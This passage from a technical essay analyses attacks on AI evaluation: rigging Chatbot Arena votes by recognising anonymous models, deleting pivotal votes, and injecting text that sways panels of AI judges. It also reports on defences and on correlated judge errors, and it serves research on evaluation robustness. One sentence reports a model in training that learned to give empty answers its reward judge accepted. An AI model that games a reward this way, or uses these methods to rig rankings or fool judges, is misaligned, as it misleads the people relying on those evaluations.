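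BARS needs this assumption too. Liu, Li and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that its certified mode returns an answer other than the model's most common one. The proof assumes independent draws from a single distribution and a known maximum number of possible answers. A panel of nine different models violates the single-distribution assumption even without an attacker, because each model has its own probability of accepting. The certified mode also needs too many votes for most panels. In one calculation with ten possible answers, it needed 1,600 to 2,000 votes to confirm a lead of 40 percentage points.

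The faster mode used in the experiments has no such proof, and its test is weakest when the first votes agree. If they are all identical, the estimated variance is zero, so the margin of error is too, and the gap passes the test as soon as the minimum number of votes is in. An attacker who controls the early positions can arrange this, but early votes can also agree by chance. When Liu, Li and colleagues simulated a version of the certified mode that lacked a correction for small samples and could stop after two answers, it wrongly confirmed a large lead in about a third of runs. With the correction, this never happened in 200,000 runs. BARS still waits for a streak of identical answers after the test, but an attacker who controls enough consecutive positions can supply that too.

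*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes random order an explicit condition. It describes software that decides how many times to test a model on a benchmark. The software stops when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score, is narrow enough. In nine trials it would have skipped 57–97% of the planned tests and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. To be valid, the method also needs the results within each group to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probabilities. The testing framework it works with can shuffle the items, but doesn't by default. Someone who could put the easy questions first might get the software to stop at an inflated score before the hard ones came up.

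For a judge panel, shuffling makes the verdicts exchangeable even when the judges differ, though it doesn't make them independent or honest.

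## What adding and deleting votes costs on model leaderboards

Researchers have measured attacks on votes most thoroughly on public leaderboards that rank AI models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. A leaderboard combines thousands or millions of votes on different prompts into one ranking, whereas a judge panel decides one item with a few votes.

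### From pairwise votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a score θᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The site then rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Suppose model A has beaten a weak model C 90 times and lost to it 10 times, B has beaten C 95 times and lost 10 times, and A and B have never met. A's lead over C is 400 × log₁₀(90/10), or 382 points, and B's is 391, so B ranks first. The table shows how a few votes would change the ranking.

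| Change to the record | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 382 | 391 | B |
| Delete one of A's wins over C | 380 | 391 | B |
| Delete one of A's losses to C | 400 | 391 | A |
| Add six wins for A over C | 393 | 391 | A |
| Add one win for C over B | 382 | 375 | A |

An upset affects a rating much more than an expected result does. Deleting one of A's losses raises A's rating by 18 points, but deleting a win lowers it by only 2, because A was already likely to win.

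In the last row, one upset moves B's and C's ratings closer together. It also puts A in first place, although A didn't take part. A's score depends on C's, so anything that makes C look stronger against B also makes A look stronger against B.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change the top model. Deleting two of the 57,477 human votes (0.003%) in a Chatbot Arena record was enough. Two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking at the time.

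There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from this record, and far more ways to choose ten, so the researchers couldn't recalculate the ranking for each. They used an approximation instead:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and choose two models whose order might change, starting with the closest pair.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing.
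3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has really changed.

The second step uses an influence function, a standard tool for estimating how a result depends on each data point. If vote n is missing, the scores change by approximately

−H⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Here xₙ records which two models met, yₙ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is the first model's probability of winning according to the fitted scores. The matrix H measures how precisely all the votes together determine the scores. In the example with A, B and C, the formula predicts that deleting one of A's losses will raise A's score by 17 points, and the exact increase is 18. For about 50,000 votes, the whole search took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

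The final check ensures that every attack the method reports works. But the method can miss attacks, for example when several votes have little effect individually but a large effect together.

The two deleted votes were both losses by the runner-up to far weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it preferred the runner-up's answer each time, so the voters may have made odd choices. Deleting these votes wouldn't necessarily make the ranking more accurate, since the leader presumably had some undeserved losses too.

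The number of deletions needed varied widely:

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes | Deletions that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| WebDev Arena | Human | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | Human | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
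| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

Rankings based on human judges were easier to change than those based on AI judges on Chatbot Arena, but the reverse was true on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are harder to change than Chatbot Arena's because of the benchmark's questions and expert annotators. MT-bench also compares only six models.

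The gap between the top two models seems to matter more than the number of votes. When the researchers removed every comparison involving Chatbot Arena's runner-up, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. The 0.003% figure therefore mostly reflects a near tie between two models. Arena also publishes rankings that treat models as equal when their confidence intervals overlap, and changing the top group in such a ranking took 29 deletions.

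Random deletions are much less dangerous. In each of 100 trials, the researchers deleted a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes. The top model stayed the same in 77 of those trials, and in all 100 on every other leaderboard in the table.

### Deleting compared with adding

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tried three kinds of attack on the same 57,477 votes. Their search changed the leader by deleting five votes, adding nine or reversing three. Adding votes was also the least efficient attack on the other leaderboards. On MT-bench, deleting 92 votes changed the leader, but adding up to 167 votes (5% of the record) did not.

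The search still needed nine added votes when it could choose only which models to compare and the higher-rated model always won, so the votes didn't have to be dishonest. This is close to adding voters in the theory, where the chair can't write the ballots either.

### Recognising anonymous models

Outsiders can't delete votes from a leaderboard, but anyone who can use the site can add them. To vote for a particular model, they have to recognise its answers. A team from Google, ETH Zurich and three American universities tested ways to do this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The simplest method, asking "Who are you?", identified the model's family more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes when an answer names the model. So the team collected answers to the same prompt from many models and trained a simple classifier on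 how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier distinguished the target model from others more than 95% of the time.

The team then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise abstained. In the table, each prompt is one interaction, whether or not the attacker voted.

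| Target | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker spends most of their effort waiting for the target model to appear, which is in about one comparison in 65 when the leaderboard has 129 models.

### Using every comparison

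*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who avoids the wait by voting on other pairs too. This works for the reason shown in the last row of the example with A, B and C. For each new pair, the attacker votes for either model, votes for a tie or abstains, whichever most improves the target's position against the model just above it. This attacker needs a classifier that can recognise every model, not just the target.

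Min and colleagues report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, compared with roughly a thousand in the first team's study. The real difference is larger, because Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker sees, which the first team calls an interaction. The first team's attacker usually needed 10,000 or more interactions to move a model up one place. Min and colleagues also chose different targets, mostly promoting models from the middle and lower parts of the ranking.

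With 20,000 new votes, an attacker raised the target model by about four places on average by voting only for it, and by about ten by voting on every pair. The attacker could raise the target by five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new comparisons.

These tests assumed that the attacker recognised every model. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the classifier identified the right model about 79% of the time. The attacker still gained about five places on average with access to the past votes, and about three with only the public scores.

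A cruder rule that requires no calculation may be enough. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated an attacker who votes for the target model if it is present and otherwise for the weaker model. Adding up to 10,000 of these votes to a record of about 100,000 raised some models by 15 places. Choosing each vote by recalculating the scores raised them by up to 20 places.

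Fleisig and colleagues also simulated an attack in which every added vote is honest. The attacker asks questions in a language that the target model handles unusually well and votes for the better answer. Prompting in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The attacker doesn't have to recognise any models, and checks for dishonest voting wouldn't flag the votes.

### What defences do to the cost

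The Google and ETH Zurich team estimated the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier),

where N is the number of actions and m is the number the site allows per account. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440 in the team's experiments.

A site can raise each of the other terms. If the attacker needs 45,000 interactions, as in the Gemini example, a limit of 100 per account forces them to obtain 450 accounts. Requiring a phone number or an established social media profile makes each account more expensive. Rejecting reused prompts adds about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker has to train a new classifier for each one, or about $99,000 in total if this applies to every interaction. But a company promoting its own model could avoid most of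 that expense by hiding a watermark in the model's answers.

Detecting dishonest votes works less well:

| Defence | Result in simulations | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who choose the same option 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from abstaining whenever the target is absent | The attacker can vote at random instead |
| Flag users whose votes would be very unlikely from an ordinary user | Caught attackers who voted at random on other pairs | The attacker can follow the public ranking on those pairs |
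| Publish slightly altered scores | Caught attackers who followed the altered ranking | Everyone else sees a less accurate ranking |
| Discard votes against a model with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning | Reduced the gain from voting on every pair to six or seven places, from nine or ten with a 90% threshold | Honest upsets disappear too |

Min and colleagues also found that an attacker who votes normally about 20% of the time can reduce the detection rate to 20% and keep more than 85% of the gain.

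The last defence in the table works by deleting votes. It would almost certainly have removed the two votes that kept Chatbot Arena's runner-up in second place, along with every other upset of that size. An operator who adds such a filter may change the top of the ranking even without an attacker.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight, as a defence against honest votes on carefully chosen prompts. They don't report a test of it.

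### What Arena has changed

When the first rigging study came out, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA tests. It knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, doesn't mention these measures, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones are in force.

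The policy affects how much effort an attack takes in other ways. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena may show new and leading models more often than others, which would shorten the wait for an attacker who wants to promote one of them. Arena also releases only a fraction of its votes, which makes the version of Min and colleagues' attack that uses the full record harder to carry out. Their other version needs only the public scores.

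Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further changes in 2026. In May, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons between two models. It corrected for two biases in these votes, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat. In June, it launched a separate leaderboard for AI agents that also uses users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent makes, so an attacker would have to imitate that behaviour as well as votes. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, which shows that operators delete votes too.

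Growth in the number of votes on record has probably made it harder to move a model up the rankings than any of these changes has. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the record. On their record of 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 could move a model up two or three places. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same move might take up to 100,000. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to that 100,000-vote record.

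### Hindsight, streams and approximate search

Huang and colleagues know every vote before they choose which to delete, so their problem is the theory's original version of deleting voters. A list of deletions that passes their final check is the kind of short proof that puts this problem in NP. If their search finds no such list, they have no comparable proof that the ranking is safe.

The rigging studies are closer to online control, because the attacker sees one pair at a time and has to vote before the next appears. But the attacker writes the ballots, and the other voters aren't trying to stop the attack. When Min and colleagues mixed in 100,000 votes from ordinary users, the attack lost about one place at most. A chair who wanted to guarantee the result would have to allow for all 100,000 votes going against the target, and probably couldn't guarantee it.

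An approximate search is enough for the attacker in both settings. Fleisig and colleagues point out that fitting Bradley–Terry scores implicitly ranks models by their Borda count, and adding or deleting voters to make a candidate win is NP-complete under Borda. But that is a worst-case result, and a leaderboard attacker can usually add or delete more votes than the minimum needed.

The number of wasted votes depends on the search method. On a stream of new comparisons, Oyarhoseini and colleagues' method needed about 74 actions on average to move a model past a chosen rank, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method. But on WebDev Arena, their search for deletions used 179 votes to change the leader, while Huang and colleagues needed 18. These searches have no worst-case limit on their errors like the one Bui and colleagues proved for approval voting, so a large number from one of them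 doesn't show that a leaderboard is safe from manipulation.

### Why nine judges are different

Much of this doesn't apply to nine judges who accept or reject a submission. All verdicts count equally, so the attacker needs only subtraction, not an influence function. Verdicts on other submissions don't affect the result, so the trick of voting on other pairs doesn't work.

Someone attacking an open leaderboard has to recognise anonymous models and find a way to vote hundreds of times, but they can spread the work over weeks. An attacker on a closed panel already knows which submission they want to promote, but they have to get an evaluator onto the panel or interfere with a verdict before the review ends.

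Random failures are far more serious on a small panel than on a large leaderboard. If a panel would accept a submission 5–4 and loses one verdict at random, there is a 56% chance that the lost verdict is an accept. Losing an accept is enough to reject the submission if the pipeline ignores the missing verdict. Chatbot Arena could lose hundreds of random votes and usually keep the same leader, even with two models almost tied at the top.

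The leaderboard results apply more directly to pipelines in which AI judges compare submissions in pairs and a program turns their votes into Bradley–Terry scores. In such a pipeline, an attacker could promote one submission by influencing comparisons between other submissions. A few surprising verdicts could also decide which of two close submissions ranks first.

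## Changing votes instead of adding or removing them

A chair who adds or deletes votes doesn't change what voters wrote on their ballots. Someone who submits text to a panel of AI judges usually can't add or delete votes, but every judge reads the text, so if it sways them, it can change several verdicts at once.

The matching attacks in election theory are manipulation, where voters cast insincere ballots, and bribery, where an outsider pays voters to change their ballots. Both have online versions.

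### Online manipulation and online bribery

*The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* studies a coalition whose members are scattered through the voting order. When a member votes, they know every earlier ballot and which later voters belong to the coalition, but not how the other later voters will vote. The problem is to determine whether this member can cast a ballot that lets the coalition guarantee a good enough winner. On the panel of nine, this corresponds to an attacker who already controls, say, judges 2, 5 and 8.

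In the online bribery problem defined by Hemaspaandra and colleagues, the briber controls no voters in advance but learns each voter's intended ballot just before the voter casts it. The briber can then pay to replace it with any other ballot, but can't return to that voter later. The price can be money, the time a canvasser spends changing someone's mind, or the risk of getting caught tampering with a ballot. On a judge panel, the briber is someone who can rewrite verdicts before they are counted.

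Like online deletion, both problems can be PSPACE-complete under voting rules constructed for the purpose. But limiting the number of votes involved makes less difference than it does for deletion. The table shows the highest possible complexity when the limit is a constant k and the winners are easy to compute. The levels are those of the polynomial hierarchy, where a problem's level is the number of alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every" in its question.

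| Attack | At most k votes | No constant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting voters | coNP (level 1) | PSPACE |
| Manipulation | Level 2k, starting with "there is" | PSPACE |
| Bribery | Level 2k + 1, starting with "for every" | PSPACE |

For manipulation, each of the k members chooses a ballot and the other voters then respond, which gives two blocks per member.

The deletion problem stays in coNP because a short plan for the future voters is enough to prove that the chair can't guarantee success. A plan against a briber would also have to cover every ballot the briber could substitute. With 20 candidates there are 20! possible ballots, too many to list, so the question needs another "for every", and each bribe adds two blocks of quantifiers. With only two options, each ballot has one possible replacement, so the plan stays short and the problem is in coNP again.

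To prove that some rules reach level 2k + 1, Hemaspaandra and colleagues had to restrict the briber's choice of whom to bribe. In their proof, the voters set the variables of a formula, and the briber is supposed to control every second block of variables. The researchers added an extra variable to each of those blocks and required it to be true. A hostile voter would make it false, so the briber has to spend all k bribes on the voters who set those blocks.

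A coalition may not know the order in which the remaining voters will vote, which is realistic for judges that run in parallel. If it wants a guarantee for every possible order, the problem falls to level 2, however many members the coalition has. The worst order for the coalition is when all its members vote first, so the problem becomes whether they can cast ballots that work however the other voters vote afterward.

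### Easy cases

The problem is again much easier for natural rules. Under plurality, the coalition does best if all its members vote for the acceptable candidate who has the most votes so far. In the worst case, all the other voters support the leading disliked candidate, so a program only has to compare these two candidates' totals.

Online manipulation is also easy when each voter approves a fixed number of candidates and all votes count equally, though the coalition members may have to respond to each honest voter in turn. Suppose there are four candidates, p, x, y and z, and each voter approves two. Honest voters and coalition members alternate, starting with an honest voter and ending with a member. The coalition wants p to share the win. If an honest voter approves x and y, the next member must approve p and z, which keeps all four candidates tied. After any other reply, the remaining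 honest voters could push a rival ahead of p.

For bribery, the results depend on whether voters differ in weight, in price or in both:

| Rule | Voters differ in | Online bribery | Bribery with all votes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Weight or price, not both | In P | In P |
| Plurality | Weight and price | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Approval | Weight or price, not both | In P | NP-complete |
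| Approval | Weight and price | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under approval voting, bribery is computationally easier online than when the briber knows every vote. A briber who knows the votes has to search for the best combination of ballots to replace. An online briber who wants a guarantee assumes that every unbribed voter will approve all the disliked candidates, and makes every bribed voter approve all the acceptable ones. The briber then only has to count approvals to see whether the bribes are enough.

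The NP-complete cases need only two candidates. If judges have different weights and different prices for being corrupted, the attacker must find a set with enough total weight to change the result and a total price within the budget. The proof uses Partition, so, as with weighted ties, the problem is hard only when the weights and prices are enormous.

### How a bribe differs from a deletion

On the panel of nine, suppose there are *a* accepts and *b* rejects so far, *r* judges still to vote, and *k* verdicts that the attacker can still change. Acceptance is certain exactly when

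a + min(k, r) > b + max(0, r − k).

Consider a panel of nine judges where a tie counts as a rejection and an attacker wants acceptance. If the count is 4–1 for acceptance with four judges to come, the attacker can guarantee acceptance by changing one verdict, since the worst result is then 5–4. Deleting one verdict doesn't guarantee it, because the count could end at 4–4. Before anyone has voted, an attacker who can change five verdicts is certain to win. An attacker who can only delete verdicts can't be certain at that point, even with nine deletions, because the judges might all reject, and deleting every rejection would leave a 0–0 tie.

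Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that if voters have equal weights and prices, a briber who wants a guarantee can save all the bribes for the last k voters, because the briber writes the new ballots. The effect of a deletion, by contrast, depends on which ballot the chair removes. Saving the bribes this way assumes a rule that treats voters alike, since under the researchers' constructed rule the briber has to bribe particular voters.

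An attacker who only wants good odds does better by changing early rejections than by waiting. Suppose each judge independently accepts with probability 0.4 and the attacker can change two verdicts. Changing the first two rejections gets the submission accepted 77% of the time. Saving both changes for judges 8 and 9 works only 58% of the time, because those judges might have accepted anyway.

### How easily a text can sway one judge

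Someone who writes the submission can change the judges' verdicts without having access to them, by including text that sways the judges who read it. This is called a shared-input attack. Research on such attacks is recent and scattered. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their 2026 survey of judge security and selected 45. They found that earlier surveys of AI judges mention attacks only briefly, if at all.

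In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test framework, RobustJudge, and used it to try 15 attacks and eight defences on 13 models. The attacker can edit only their own answer and can't change the judge's instructions, intercept messages or see competing answers. Digital signatures and encryption don't help against these attacks, because the attacker is the legitimate author of the altered answer.

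The researchers had a small model write poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and added each attack to them. The judge then either scored the answer from 1 to 10 or compared it with a good reference answer. In translation tests with four judges, the strongest attack combined several kinds of injected text and succeeded 94.6% of the time with scoring and 51.1% with comparison.

For an accept-or-reject panel, the first figure is misleadingly high because it counts any rise in the score that a change in quality doesn't explain, and a rise from 2 to 3 wouldn't get a submission past a threshold of 6. The second figure is closer to a measure of changed verdicts, but it includes any comparisons that the judge would have got wrong without an attack.

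Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the poor answer beat the reference in 74% of comparisons for code summaries and 70% for text summaries, but only 28–31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. Rates also differed between judges on the same task, such as 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Mistral-7B in mathematics.

Strong reasoning ability did not make a judge immune to attack. In a test of ten judges against seven attacks, the attacks raised the scores given by GPT-5 in 83% of cases, though usually only slightly, and those given by gpt-oss-120B in 92%. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for current judges.

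An attack doesn't have to contain instructions. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied answers with no content. They noticed the problem when a model they were training began to produce short, empty answers because the judge that supplied its rewards kept marking them correct. They then gave the same ten trivial answers to 12 judges on five sets of questions. Each judge saw the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched.

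| Judge | Trivial answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

### Whether one text works on several judges

An attack on a panel has to work on more than one model. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input*, Maloyan (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between judges, using an automated search that adapts the attack text to a particular judge. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. Against the judge they were adapted to, attacks had success rates from 42.9% (Claude 3 Opus) to 73.8% (Gemma-3-4B). When Maloyan tried texts developed for one open model on another, 50.5–62.6%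 of them still worked. Two of the three open judges were Gemma models, so some of this transfer may be between models of the same family.

The RobustJudge results suggest that how well an attack transfers between judges depends on the kind of attack. The combined attack, which uses fixed text not adapted to any judge, was the strongest on all four judges. Attacks that relied on the internal workings of one model transferred poorly, and on average they lowered the scores after allowing for changes in answer quality. An attacker who doesn't know which models are on the panel may therefore do better with a generic attack than with a highly optimised one.

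### What a panel adds

Maloyan also tested the adaptive attack on committees of different models that decide by majority vote:

| Judges | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Committee of 3 | 39.4% |
| Committee of 5 | 26.8% |
| Committee of 7 | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports a reduction of 47–55 percentage points for committees of five to seven, but this is compared with Gemma-3-4B, the weakest single judge. A committee of three was hardly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, given margins of error of about seven points. The committee of seven was clearly better than any single judge.

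If all seven judges were equally likely to fail, and failed independently, a success rate of 19.3% would mean that the attack swayed each of them about 35% of the time. That is lower than the rate for any single judge Maloyan tested, which fits the thesis's explanation that text adapted to one model works less well on others. An attacker who could test drafts on the whole committee might do better. The search used about 1,000 queries to the target model per attack, and an attacker who knows which models the pipeline uses could run it on several of them.

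Majority voting helps only if the attack sways a typical judge less than half the time. If the attack succeeds more often than that, adding judges makes the panel easier to fool. With nine independent judges, a 30% chance of swaying each one gives a 10% chance of swaying the majority, but a 60% chance of swaying each one gives a 73% chance of swaying the majority.

In Maloyan's preliminary experiments, committees of models from one family gained much less than mixed committees, presumably because related models share weaknesses. The thesis gives no figures for this, so it doesn't show how different the models have to be.

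Asking one model several times is even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had a judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered the share of trivial answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 12.6% to 40.4%. The researchers introduced the reasoning and the voting together, so it isn't clear which made Qwen2.5-7B worse.

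### Defences at the input

An operator can also try to stop the attack before it reaches the judges. Li and colleagues compared defences on translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded with no defence. For filters, the last column shows the share of honest inputs they let through. For the other defences, it shows how closely the judge's scores on honest inputs matched its usual ones.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest evaluation preserved |
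|---|---|---|
| Split the text into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Reject passages that a language model finds improbable | 22% | 40% |
| Ask another language model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Mark where the submission begins and ends | 61% | 93% |
| Warn the judge about attacks | 62% | 93% |

None of the eight defences did well on both measures, and the tests didn't include attackers who knew which defence they faced. In Maloyan's tests, three filters let through 58–68% of attacks when used separately and 42% when used together, about the same as a mixed committee of three.

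If every judge on the panel looked for attacks, one judge that noticed an attack could send the submission to a human, but the panel would also flag more honest submissions. A detector that lets through two-thirds of honest submissions isn't accurate enough for this. If nine such detectors made independent mistakes, only 2.6% of honest submissions would get past all of them.

Changing the judge's instructions is easy and can matter more than changing the model. Under one attack, Mistral-7B chose the poor translation 96% of the time with one widely used set of instructions and 38% with another. Li and colleagues tried combinations of standard components, such as a list of criteria or a request that the judge first write its own answer. The best combination reduced the rate to 14%. They had chosen that combination using a different judge and only one pair of languages, so it carried over fairly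 well.

The best results came from defences against one specific weakness. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to an existing training set of 160,000 examples. Judges trained on the expanded set accepted almost none of the trivial answers, none of which had been in the training data. The smaller judge still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Hiding the question, so that the judge only compares the response with the correct answer, reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. Hiding the question also requires a known correct answer, which panels reviewing papers or code changes usually don't have.

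### Why a budget in voters gives the wrong price

Control and ordinary bribery both charge the attacker for each voter. The author of a submission pays for one text, however many judges it sways:

| Attack on nine judges | What the attacker pays for | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Drop verdicts | Each verdict | 1 per verdict |
| Inject evaluators | Each evaluator | 1 per evaluator |
| Rewrite verdicts | Each verdict | 2 per verdict |
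| Edit the submission | One text | 2 for every judge it sways, up to 18 |

If an edit turns *g* rejects into accepts and *l* accepts into rejects, the margin moves by 2(g − l). Suppose a submission would lose 3–6, and an edit has a 50% chance of swaying each of the six judges who would reject it, without changing the other three verdicts. On average it changes three verdicts, for a 6–3 win. All nine verdicts still arrive, correctly signed, from the right judges, so checking for missing verdicts would not reveal the edit. An operator who considered only dropped verdicts would conclude that the attacker needs to drop four, and might think the panel safe because someone would notice that many missing.

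Zhao and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models as judges of school arithmetic, and the models accepted one of the trivial answers at rates ranging from 6% to 91%. The rates add up to 3.75, so a panel of these seven judges would give this answer 3.75 votes on average, when it deserves none. This average holds even if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, but how often the answer would win a majority depends on whether they do.

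A bigger panel usually means a larger margin, so an attacker has to drop or inject more votes to change the outcome. A bigger panel makes changing votes harder only if the new judges resist text that sways the others.

The timing also differs from that of online bribery. The author has to finish the text before the first judge votes, so they can't react to the verdicts as they arrive. In that respect the author is weaker than the chair, but they can test drafts on copies of the judges and may be able to resubmit after a rejection.

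### When control is still the right model

The control model fits attackers who run part of the infrastructure but can't edit the item. Suppose a contractor operates the message queue between the judges and the program that counts their verdicts. If each judge signs its verdict, the contractor can drop verdicts but can't alter them, which is control by deleting voters. Without signatures, the contractor can also rewrite verdicts, which is online bribery. The control model also fits someone who can only register extra evaluators or decide which judges serve on which panel, and the formulas for adding voters or assigning them to groups apply.

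Control also describes attacks by a rival who wants someone else's submission rejected. The rival can't insert anything into its text, so they have to add hostile evaluators to the panel or keep favourable verdicts from being counted.

Some attacks fit both models. For example, text that makes a strict judge refuse to answer is a shared-input attack, but it removes that judge's vote instead of changing it, so the results for dropped verdicts apply.

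## Judges whose votes depend on each other

In the control model, adding or deleting one voter leaves every other ballot unchanged. Most of the calculations for the panel of nine also assume that the judges err independently. Real AI judges often make the same mistakes, and in some pipelines they read each other's verdicts before voting.

### The effective number of votes

Score a judge 1 on each item it gets wrong and 0 on each item it gets right. The correlation φ between two judges' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Suppose that k judges have the same error rate ε and that every pair has correlation φ. The share of judges who are wrong on an item then has the variance

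ε(1 − ε)/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ),

a formula that *SLMJury* uses to explain why its panels gained so little. If the judges are independent, the last factor is 1. Otherwise, the share varies as much as it would on a smaller panel of independent judges, with

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

members. This is the effective number of votes. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/φ, about 2.56, so even a thousand such judges would be worth less than three independent ones.

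The 0.391 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Its panel had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the most common choice among 100 human annotators. Three other tests also had 1,000 items each.

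| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choose the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choose the better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions come from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently of the others. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 75% of the time, which is more often than the panel of nine was.

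All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the test deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, but on 22 of those pairs fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

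Most attempts to repair the panel failed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and adding randomness left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered it to 1.93. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Weighting judges by their correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

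*SLMJury* reported a similar result for small models. The best of the ten three-judge panels that could be formed from its top five judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4. That gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.12 points.

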